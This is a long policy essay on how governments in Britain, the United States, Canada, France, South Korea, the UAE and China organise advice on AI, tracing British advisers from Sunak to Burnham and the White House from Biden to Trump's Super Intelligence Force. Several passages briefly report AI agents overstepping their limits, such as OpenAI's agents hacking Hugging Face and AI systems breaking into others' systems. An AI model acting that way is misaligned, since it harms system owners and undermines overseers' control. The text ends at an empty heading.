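An adviser's right role depends on the problem. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national abortion policy. Everyone wants to survive the tornado, so people mostly need to know where it is heading. Facts alone won't settle abortion policy, because people disagree about values.

Much of the argument about AI risk is over whether it more closely resembles an emergency, like an approaching tornado, or a political choice. Those who expect loss of control within a few years see an emergency, and think an adviser who patiently lists options is wasting time. Sceptics see a political choice about growth, rivalry with China and how much caution is justified, and they regard calls for urgent action as advocacy. A cyberattack in progress is clearly closer to an emergency. Testing before release is harder to place, because the size of the danger is uncertain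 and people also value speed differently. An adviser does best to lay out the options on testing, while staying ready to give a blunt warning if the evidence becomes much clearer.

Pielke thinks it is very hard for any single person to be a science arbiter or an honest broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. He would give both tasks to committees that have authority and good connections to policymakers. This is a serious objection to having one AI adviser. The adviser can partly meet it by asking a testing institute for the facts and advocates on both sides for their best case, then writing up the options. But whoever writes the options has some power over the decision. Leaders often choose the middle option, so an adviser can get a favoured policy through by placing it between two extremes.

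Leaders will also ask what the adviser would do. An adviser who refuses to answer will seem useless. One who sets out the options first, then gives a recommendation and says it is a personal judgement, is advocating openly, which is much better than doing so covertly.

### Where advisers sit and who controls them

Political scientists who study advice treat a leader's adviser as one source among many. John Halligan introduced the term "policy advisory system" in 1995 for all the sources of advice a government draws on. Researchers sort these sources by whether they are inside or outside government and by how much the government controls them, according to the Australia and New Zealand School of Government.

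A personal AI adviser works inside government and under the leader's tight control, since the leader can end the arrangement at short notice. The staff of a testing institute also work inside government, but ministers do not normally dictate their findings. Members of an advisory council mostly work outside government, though the leader picks them. The heads of AI companies and campaigners such as ControlAI work outside government, and no government controls what they say.

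The Canadian political scientists Craft and Howlett point out that older research assumed influence depended on location and control, so that the people closest to power mattered most. *The dual dynamics of policy advisory systems* examines two changes that complicate this picture. Governments take more of their advice from outside (externalisation), and the advice has become more political (politicisation).

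Both changes are especially visible in AI. A few companies hold the most important facts about frontier models, so even a prime minister's closest adviser may know less about the latest system than an engineer at one of those companies. Marciano and Craft (2023) argue in *Theorising policy advisory system management* that researchers should look beyond control to how governments manage their advice, and they sort that management into four forms: authoritative, dependent, laissez-faire and absent. On frontier AI, most governments are probably closest to dependent, because they actively seek information but rely on companies to supply it. A good adviser can reduce this dependence by knowing whom to ask and when an answer is incomplete, but can't end it.

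### Five countries' arrangements

Governments outside Britain and the United States have built quite different posts.

| Post | Date | Reporting line | Powers | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Prime Minister's National Council on AI | October 2026 | Advises the prime minister | Advice only | 13 members |
| France: president's special envoy for AI | Before the February 2025 Paris summit | President | Summits and diplomacy | Anne Bouverot held the title in February 2026 |
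| France: presidential adviser on attractiveness, AI and digital policy | Current holder since August 2026 | President | Advice and follow-up of French commitments | Clara Chappaz |
| South Korea: senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning | 2025 | President's office | Coordinates ministries, with vice-ministerial rank | Lee Hae-min, named in August 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates: minister of state for AI | 2017 | Member of the government | Ministerial office | Omar Al Olama, the first holder |
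| China: Politburo study sessions on AI | October 2018 and April 2025 | Experts address the Politburo, with Xi Jinping presiding | Lecture and proposals | Sessions continue on other subjects |

**Canada's** AI council has a broad membership and remit. Carney's appointees include Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Other members include investors, a former national security adviser and the head of Canada's largest pension fund manager, according to BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council*. The council will advise on AI safety, but also on speeding up adoption, building "national champions" and securing Canadian infrastructure. Western Standard reports that the government wants 60% AI adoption by 2034, up from just over 12%. With two safety specialists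 among its 13 members, the council may struggle to keep catastrophic risk on its agenda.

*Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists three other federal advisory councils: one that gives the innovation minister more technical advice, one on AI and labour, and one on AI and culture. Carney's office says that his new council will cover all of government and that he will help to set its agenda. Helping to set the agenda should make him more likely to listen to the council, but it also lets him avoid questions he would rather not hear answered.

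**France** divides the work among several people. A year after the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot, the president's special envoy for AI, was still explaining its results ahead of the next summit in India, speaking mostly about energy, jobs and fair access (Hindustan Times, *Benefits should be equal, not for a few*). Chappaz advises the president at the Élysée Palace. Anne Le Hénanff, a minister, answers to parliament, and senators questioned her on the government's AI strategy on 4 November 2026 (Molierac, 2026, *Souveraineté et emplois*).

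Chappaz has already been a minister for AI and an ambassador for digital affairs, so she brings continuity to a post that lacks it. She was appointed less than a year before the 2027 presidential election, and the next president may want somebody else.

South Korea has the most elaborate system. The AI secretary coordinates ministries, while the science ministry carries out policy and a national AI strategy committee of officials, business people and academics plans for the longer term (장 2026, *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"*). Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee who helped pass the country's AI Basic Act as a legislator, became secretary at the end of August. Ha Jung-woo, the first AI secretary, returned as the committee's vice-chair on the same day.

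Both jobs had been empty for months. Ha had resigned in April to run in a parliamentary by-election, and the committee's previous vice-chair, Im Moon-young, had also left to run for office. In June the president's office still had not chosen a new secretary. The secretary's staff also cover science, population and climate. In a newspaper column, *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다*, 정 (2026) worries that AI will crowd these out. An official whose title includes AI may also be expected to promote it, which raises the question of who in the office would argue for caution.

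**The United Arab Emirates** went furthest in making AI advice a formal government post. In 2017 it appointed Omar Al Olama minister of state for AI, the first such minister in the world. Entrepreneur Middle East's *The 100* adds that he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office in 2023, so he has had both a minister's rank and an adviser's closeness to the prime minister. In July 2026 he represented the country's president at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. There he said the government would use AI agents in half of its operations within two years, according to Zawya's *On behalf of the UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates*.

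Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, takes some AI risks seriously. In The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026), he called for a global agreement on autonomous weapons, warned that one incident in which AI "exits the sandbox" and harms people would damage trust for a long time, and described a "control tower" to which every AI agent in the federal government must connect. Khaleej Times' *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating* (2026) reports that he also told a summit audience that politicians elsewhere were losing elections over data centres while the Emirates were "doubling down". He is both his government's chief promoter of AI and one of its main voices on the dangers. Combining these roles can speed up decisions, but if they conflict, nobody of equal standing could argue the other side.

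**China** has no obvious equivalent of a personal AI adviser, but its leaders have studied AI as a group. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top group of about two dozen officials, holds regular study sessions. In most of them, an academic or official gives a lecture, makes policy proposals and listens to the members discuss the subject, according to People's Daily Online's list of the sessions. The Politburo held 27 sessions between October 2022 and July 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. The sessions on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025 were about AI.

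Xi said at the 2018 session that AI was a strategic technology that could decide whether China took advantage of the next industrial revolution, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News. The 2025 session's title covered both development and regulation, but Xi still focused largely on self-reliance in chips and basic software. Four days later he visited an AI company incubator in Shanghai. The State Council, China's cabinet, held its own session in February 2026, with a lecture by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Premier Li Qiang then called for large-scale commercial use of AI and stronger governance, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet.

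A session has an advantage over an adviser because every senior leader hears the same explanation at once. In his speeches afterwards, Xi also tells officials across the country what matters. But a lecture is a single event that the leadership arranges for itself, and a lecturer who doubts the official line has little reason to say so.

### One adviser, a council or a permanent office?

A single adviser can respond faster than a council. When Burnham phoned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on a Saturday, one trusted person could have prepared him within an hour, while a council of 13 people with other jobs could hardly have met that quickly. Leaders also speak more freely to one person, and an adviser who knows what a leader is worried about can address that worry instead of the official question.

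A council has broader expertise than a single adviser, which helps because AI risk involves machine learning, cybersecurity, law, diplomacy and economics. Members can catch each other's mistakes, and they risk less by disagreeing with the leader because they have other jobs. But councils tend to be slow and to agree on recommendations vague enough for everyone to sign. Their members are also not always independent of the leader. Carney chose all the members of his council, and one of them, Senator Thomas Pitfield, previously advised him on AI from inside his office.

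Permanent offices preserve institutional knowledge when individual advisers leave. South Korea has a council of chief AI officers, made up of vice-ministers and deputy heads of regional governments. Herald Business' *Seoul names acting deputy mayor Jung Sang-hoon* reports that the AI Basic Act made it a statutory body on 22 January 2026. When the country's two best-known AI advisers left to run for office that spring, the law still required somebody to do this work. But such officials may be cautious and slow, and they rarely see the president.

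Incidents require speed and trust, so a leader needs one person to phone. Recursive self-improvement could take years to unfold, longer than many leaders stay in office, so watching it requires people who keep their jobs and records after an election. The best combination is probably a personal adviser and a permanent testing body whose directors may write to the leader without going through the adviser, because a leader with only an adviser has no easy way to find out what the adviser left out. Burnham already had something like this combination when AISI's letter reached him.

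## How has the British prime minister's AI adviser worked in practice?

Three British prime ministers from two parties have had an AI adviser since 2023. Each wanted something different from the job, but it has kept going to the same few people.

### Sunak's advisers

Rishi Sunak divided the work between several people. In June 2023 his government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and safety research was a "key focus" before that autumn's summit. He also had delegated authority to make decisions quickly, so he was closer to an executive than an adviser.

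Matt Clifford prepared the AI Safety Summit with Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser. Black had also been Britain's G7 and G20 "sherpa", the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit. According to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*, their brief was to rally "leading AI nations, companies and experts" and develop a shared approach to reducing AI's risks. Clifford ran an investment firm, and hardly anyone from the private sector had held this kind of diplomatic post. The pairing made sense because Black knew how governments negotiate and Clifford knew people who ran technology companies.

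They had little time to prepare, and when the government announced their names on 10 August 2023, it had not yet confirmed the summit's dates. It later published five objectives, and the two men began talks with other countries and some of the frontier companies, according to the UK government. Sunak had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) earlier that year to bring this sort of work together. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, dates his appointment from 1 August to 2 November, the last day of the summit.

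Six days later MPs put about a hundred questions to Clifford and a senior DSIT official, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records. Personal advisers seldom have to explain their work in public like this.

Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, was Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street from 2023. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, his official biography, credits him with leading Britain's AI strategy, including the Bletchley Park summit and the founding of AISI. The government had credited Clifford and Black with some of the same work. Probably all three deserve some credit, with de Zoete handling the prime minister's side and the others dealing with foreign governments and companies. De Zoete also co-led negotiations for the next summit, in Seoul in 2024.

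De Zoete held a civil service post (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Civil servants normally stay when the government changes, but de Zoete left in July 2024, the month Sunak lost the election (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*).

### Clifford's Action Plan

Clifford stayed on under Keir Starmer but took up a new subject. From 22 July to 3 September 2024, he reviewed how Britain could benefit from AI. In the review's terms of reference, the UK government asked for a plan to "capture the opportunities of AI to enhance growth and productivity". Formally, he worked for the technology secretary, who told MPs in the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025) that he had commissioned the plan. The government published the plan and its response on 13 January 2025, more than four months after the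 review ended. The plan made 50 recommendations for growing the British AI industry, spreading the use of AI and improving products and services.

On the same day Starmer made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser, to get the recommendations carried out. Under the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), he would advise on four things:

- policies to help the AI sector grow and other businesses to use AI
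- ways to attract talented people and leading entrepreneurs
- Britain's own ("sovereign") AI capability
- relations with AI companies, as a kind of ambassador

Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Matt Clifford* that Clifford's job as the prime minister's AI adviser was unpaid and that ministers had appointed him directly. He reported to both Starmer and the technology secretary.

An adviser who carries out his own plan knows the purpose of each recommendation and can press slow departments to act, but he has little reason to admit that a recommendation was wrong. In Clifford's case, there was little time for either effect to appear. His term was due to run until January 2026, but he left at the end of July 2025 for family reasons, according to Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months*.

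Parts of the plan went ahead without him. In January 2026 the Treasury followed one of his recommendations and appointed two bank executives as volunteer "AI champions" for financial services. Computer Weekly's *UK government appoints banking tech bosses as AI champions* quotes an industry expert who approved of the appointments but wanted more than two champions. The appointments coincided with a report in which MPs said that regulators' approach to AI was exposing the public and the financial system to "potential serious harm".

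The plan's larger projects have had mixed results. DSIT set up AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get access to power and their own approval process. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that OpenAI then pulled out of one of the first big projects, blaming regulation and energy prices. A £500 million Sovereign AI Fund opened in April 2026 and has invested in a handful of British companies. A count of completed recommendations would hide these differences, because it would give naming two champions the same weight as building the data centres.

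### Leung's two jobs

In August 2025 Starmer replaced Clifford with Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, who had helped to build the institute from its early days. She kept her old job and, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), split her time between Downing Street and AISI. Like Clifford, she reported to both Starmer and the technology secretary.

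The arrangement let Starmer hear AISI's test results from someone who understood how the institute had run the tests. But a leader also needs to know when a test is weak or when the testers overstate a result, and that is harder to learn from someone who helps run the institute. When AISI's first trends report came out, Leung praised it as the most robust public evidence yet from a government body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology quoted her under both titles, so the prime minister's adviser was vouching for her own institute's work.

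Leung's work went beyond her background in safety. When she left the post, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with establishing Growth Zones across Britain. In May 2026 she told The New York Times that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology was moving compared with the governments that had to respond to it. The British government reorganised itself in July 2026.

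### Who reports to whom under Burnham

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT on his first full day. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists where its work went. Science and innovation went to the business department. Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which modernises public services, went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the centre of government, in the Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

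Burnham made Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, though not as a full member. Narayan divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. Having a minister at this level makes it clearer whom MPs can question. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ask him about the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), gave him two weeks to reply.

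The AI Taskforce, which Burnham launched on 24 July, has a more complicated chain of command. Patrick Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. According to the UK government, Narayan leads the taskforce, which reports to both Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. It shares an office with the First Secretary of State, Louise Haigh. Ollie Ilott became the senior official in charge in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Vallance therefore has the most direct access to the prime minister, but the staff answer to others. This should cause few problems while he and Narayan agree. If they disagree, the staff may get conflicting accounts of what the prime minister wants.

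Hogarth, Clifford and Leung had all reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, which gave them access to the leader and a department that could act on their advice. The adviser lost that department when DSIT was abolished. In the new structure, the prime minister's AI adviser would support the taskforce.

On 30 November Burnham added the Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Its decisions bind all the departments that now share AI policy, whereas a taskforce chair or an adviser can only try to persuade them.

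### From risk to growth and part of the way back

The official descriptions of these posts show how the balance between growth and risk has moved.

| Date | Post | Stated purpose | Reporting to |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce (Hogarth) | Lead "vital AI safety research" while "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" | Prime minister and technology secretary |
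| August 2023 | Representatives for the AI Safety Summit (Clifford and Black) | "a shared approach to mitigating the risks of AI" | Prime minister |
| July 2024 | Lead reviewer of the Action Plan (Clifford) | "capture the opportunities of AI to enhance growth and productivity" | Technology secretary |
| January 2025 | AI Opportunities Adviser (Clifford) | "seize the opportunities of AI and build the UK's AI capabilities" | Prime minister and technology secretary |
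| August 2025 | AI adviser (Leung) | "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI" | Prime minister and technology secretary |
| July 2026 | Chair of the AI Taskforce (Vallance) | "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity" | Prime minister |
| November 2026 | Chair of the Cabinet committee on AI (Burnham) | "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely" | – |

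The announcement of Hogarth's appointment uses the word "safety" more than a dozen times, though it also promises economic benefits. The announcements for Clifford in 2025, Leung in 2025 and Vallance in 2026 contain neither "safety" nor "risk". Leung's brief comes closest with "prepare for the impacts", which could mean loss of control or just as easily job losses. Sunak's and Burnham's governments both modelled their taskforces on the Covid vaccine unit, but Sunak's was to do safety research, while Burnham's was to improve public services and the economy.

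Press releases are an imperfect guide to what advisers do because ministers use them for publicity. Starmer's government may also have left risk out of Clifford's brief because AISI was already working on it, and an adviser with a growth brief can still raise dangers in private. But time with a prime minister is scarce, and in the first half of 2025 Clifford's role as Starmer's AI adviser was to talk about opportunities.

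The changes in the adviser's brief seem to have come more from the prime ministers than from their advisers. In June 2023 Clifford was warning on television about weapons made with AI's help. Nineteen months later he was working on investment and adoption. He may have become less worried, but the simpler explanation is that a different prime minister had given him a different brief. De Zoete's career also suggests this. He helped to found AISI under Sunak, returned in March 2026 as a part-time adviser to DSIT on AI and investment, and became AISI's director that August.

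Burnham's government has restored some of the language about risk. In September it gave the taskforce a security adviser, and the Cabinet committee's remit includes managing AI safely. Burnham changed his own mind over the same months.

### Did the reorganisation cost time?

Many people who work on British technology policy thought abolishing DSIT was a mistake. Dunlop makes this case in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She argues that DSIT had struggled at first to influence other departments and was just becoming effective. New computer systems, changes to pay and lost working time can bring the cost of a reorganisation to hundreds of millions of pounds. She points out that Narayan now has duties in two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service or the AI incubator inside it.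 She thinks Burnham should have given DSIT more backing instead of breaking it up.

Two of the government's AI advisers, one former and one current, agreed. Clifford called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time, according to Raconteur. Hogarth, who was still chairing AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The outgoing technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had said in January that Britain had two years to secure a foothold in AI, and Raconteur cites industry estimates that the changes could use up six months of that.

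There is some evidence of delay. A consultant who works closely with the government said he had given up on getting any work done before September or October (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Two weeks after the announcement, MPs complained that ministers' responsibilities were still unclear and that thousands of civil servants did not know where they would go (Times Higher Education, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*).

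AISI was also slow to deal with Parliament. The Commons business committee asked to meet it in July and heard nothing definite until September, when AISI proposed a date on which MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI was changing both its parent department and its director at the time, but nobody has shown that this caused the delay.

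The government replies that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in the departments that deal with industry, culture and public services. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, says the change brings technology closer to industrial policy. Gavin Freeguard, a former Institute for Government programme director, told Ball that DSIT had suffered from low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress, and was too heavily influenced by American technology companies. Although constant restructuring is a poor reason to restructure again, his criticisms suggest that keeping DSIT would also have had problems.

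The government's argument is most convincing on the everyday use of AI, because hospitals and factories have to adopt it themselves and a technology department can't do that for them. But the criticism is also strongest here. In *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, Wilson (2026) objects to spreading AI across several departments, and Ball worries that nobody will be able to manage it. Tom Loosemore, co-founder of the Government Digital Service, noted that the business department would oversee the adoption of AI and preparation for its effects, the culture department would have the incubator, and the centre of government would have AISI.

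The reorganisation moved AISI and AI strategy next to the prime minister, from a department that had found it hard to influence others. Some of the work on frontier technology went to the business department, but the risk side of the policy is probably still less scattered than the growth side, which is the opposite of what Burnham's July announcements emphasised. Despite the disruption, AISI sent Burnham a substantial letter in November, though the web page where it published the letter still described the institute as part of DSIT.

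### An empty post in November

On 23 September Leung announced she would leave both her full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and became the taskforce's security adviser, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course" in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

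A month later, Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, describes the vacancy as one of several in his policy unit. The new adviser would prepare for AI's effects on work, particularly the loss of junior professional jobs for new graduates, and advise on frontier AI and public services. Downing Street had apparently not named anyone by early December.

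Burnham had no AI adviser in the strict sense when he phoned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis and read AISI's letter to MPs. He had a minister, a taskforce chair and the directors of a testing institute. A prime minister can take up AI risk without a personal adviser, provided somebody else can reach him. It helped that de Zoete, who co-signed the letter, had worked in Downing Street and knew what would be useful to a prime minister.

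This doesn't prove that the post is unnecessary. Leung was still the adviser in September, when Burnham's public position first shifted, though Burnham later gave the credit to Narayan. A full-time adviser in October might also have shown him the evidence on automated AI research before an attack on a government department made it urgent.

### What lasted

The adviser's post has been fragile. Downing Street had no AI adviser for about six months after de Zoete left, although Clifford was writing his plan for some of that time. Clifford then lasted six and a half months and Leung just over 13. Both left for personal reasons, not over policy, but the job changed each time. The title of AI Opportunities Adviser ended when Clifford left, and AISI's laboratory lost its direct link to the prime minister's office when Leung did. The letter of November 2026 was a more formal substitute for that link.

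AISI has survived three prime ministers, a change of party, a change of name and the abolition of its parent department, although its leaders have changed as often as the advisers. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Ilott, the founding director, moved to DSIT as interim head of AI and that Adam Beaumont of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, took over temporarily. Beaumont returned to GCHQ when de Zoete arrived, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

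Much of the continuity comes from people moving between these jobs. Ilott has led AISI, DSIT's AI work and now Burnham's taskforce. De Zoete advised a Conservative prime minister and then a Labour department. Trendall reports that a Labour MP, Josh Simons, welcomed him as "exactly what we need more of". New ministers benefit because this group knows how AISI began and what the companies have promised. But a government that keeps choosing from the same small circle is likely to hear a narrow range of views, and several people in that circle have also invested in technology companies.

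The next adviser will have less room to act than de Zoete did in 2023, because Burnham has a minister for AI who attends Cabinet, a taskforce with its own chair and security adviser, and a committee he runs himself. The adviser's most useful task may be to tell him when these people disagree.

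## How has the White House organised advice on AI?

An American president can appoint most White House staff, including an AI adviser, without a Senate vote, and decides their titles and duties. But legal power over companies lies with agencies such as the Department of Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, so the adviser has to get them to act. Since 2023 presidents have tried three arrangements: Joe Biden's team of permanent staff, Donald Trump's part-time AI czar, and a task force that Trump set up in October 2026 under his intelligence chief.

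### Biden's team

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who had watched *Mission: Impossible* with Biden at Camp David, coordinated the work. He specialised in domestic policy, not AI, but his position made him valuable because when a deputy chief of staff asks a department for something, its officials assume the president wants it.

Other Biden advisers knew more about the technology. Ben Buchanan, an academic who had written books on hacking and on AI in national security, became special adviser on AI in 2023. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, led the White House science office. The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, dealt with military uses of AI, chip exports and other governments. Biden also had outside advisers on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology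 (PCAST). Minutes of an April 2024 meeting (PCAST, 2024) record Prabhakar's account of how AI became a priority for Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. The council discussed AI with Biden in 2023, and the White House took several actions that year, ending with the executive order of 30 October.

Reed's group prepared the executive order, a president's written instruction to the government, in stages. In the summer of 2023 senior staff met about AI two or three times a week. In July they persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to promise security testing before release, a step that needed no new law. Staff also looked for powers that agencies already had and wrote the order around them. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, many with a deadline. For example, the Commerce Department had 90 days to start using a 1950 law on defence production to require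 developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. The order also created a White House AI Council with Reed as chair, so departments had to report their progress to someone close to the president.

The National Security Council's staff used a similar method for defence and intelligence. Their memorandum of October 2024 made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered models for testing. Both documents are weak because staff can't give an agency a power that Congress has withheld, and the next president can cancel the instructions, as Trump did with Biden's order on his first day in office.

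In March 2025, weeks after leaving the White House, Buchanan told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that he expected AI systems to be able to do most of the thinking work people do within a few years, quite likely during Trump's second term. He added that the Pentagon had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space and the internet, but not for this technology, so officials couldn't count on understanding it before anyone else did.

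If Buchanan believed this in office, the order looks modest. It made the largest developers report their test results but did not require their models to pass any test. Klein pressed him on how little the government had done to prepare for the effect on jobs. The order was modest partly because an executive order could not go much further without Congress. Buchanan was also speaking after leaving office, with a record to defend, and under his forecast the hardest decisions would fall to his successors. Still, AISI's letter to Andy Burnham 20 months later makes the forecast seem less bold than it did at the time.

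### A czar with 130 days a year

In December 2024, before taking office, Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for his campaign, as his "AI and crypto czar". Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep private work but serve at most 130 days in any 365. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, took over the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan, another investor, became senior policy adviser on AI. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sacks and Krishnan were experts in technology investment, not in the technical evaluation of AI models.

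In January 2025 Trump gave Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. They published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It recommends more than 90 actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and sell American AI abroad while keeping the best chips from rivals.

The plan takes AI risk more seriously than its language about winning a race suggests. It recommends research into how models work and how to control them, and government tests of frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It would also require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. In a briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing on the plan, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that it matched many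 of the 89 recommendations a bipartisan House task force had made in December 2024, including better evaluation of AI. But the plan mostly recommends actions without setting dates, so agencies could put them off more easily than the tasks in Biden's order.

Sacks did not spend all of his limited working days on frontier AI. His title also covered cryptocurrencies, and the White House (2025) lists the holder of his post as a member of an AI education task force, alongside several Cabinet secretaries and the First Lady's chief of staff.

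### The attempt to override state laws

American states can pass their own AI laws unless Congress overrides them. Sacks argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, particularly small ones, and help China catch up. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a ban to the annual defence bill failed that autumn.

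Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a bill for Congress. The Justice Department announced its team on 9 January 2026, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the team still has to persuade judges to block the laws it challenges.

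This matters for AI risk because some of the few binding American rules on frontier AI are state laws. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Sacks reasonably argued that one national standard would be simpler than 50 state ones, and some of the companies' critics would like one too. But they object that Congress would be abolishing the states' rules before agreeing on a replacement.

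The episode shows that a czar can have more influence over the president than over the Senate. Sacks got Trump to sign an order, but only one senator voted for Sacks's policy, even though Republicans controlled the Senate.

### Six months without a czar

Sacks left the post when his time as a special government employee ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. In 2025, Democratic senators had asked whether he was keeping to the 130-day limit on such employment. He became co-chair of PCAST with Kratsios in March 2026. Trump wanted technology policy to keep moving fast, and Sacks said, "That’s exactly what we will do," according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*.

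His new job covered a wider subject but put him in a weaker position, because PCAST writes reports and does not coordinate agencies. Trump had relaunched the council in January 2025, promising to bring together "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Wccftech's *President Trump Assembles an AI ‘Dream Team’ to Advise America’s Future* reports that more than a year later he named its first members, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Under Biden, Prabhakar had co-chaired the council with Frances Arnold, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, and Maria Zuber, a geophysicist.

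Krishnan also left during 2026, and Trump did not name another AI czar until October. The post was therefore vacant when Trump signed his June order on early access to advanced models, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and when AI companies began to report that their systems were breaking into other people's systems.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton had become director of national intelligence, the official who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, only two months earlier. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has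 never been an AI researcher or technology executive.

The Force's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part as outsiders. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

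The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started the group's 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027. By then, the Force must give Trump a report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The White House can extend the Force or hand its work to an agency. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

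Officials told The Wall Street Journal that the Force would rely mainly on industry to manage risk and would strengthen the government's response using existing powers. This is close to Sacks's approach, but his plan was mostly about how to build more AI, while Clayton's charter is largely about what happens when AI goes wrong.

### Its work so far

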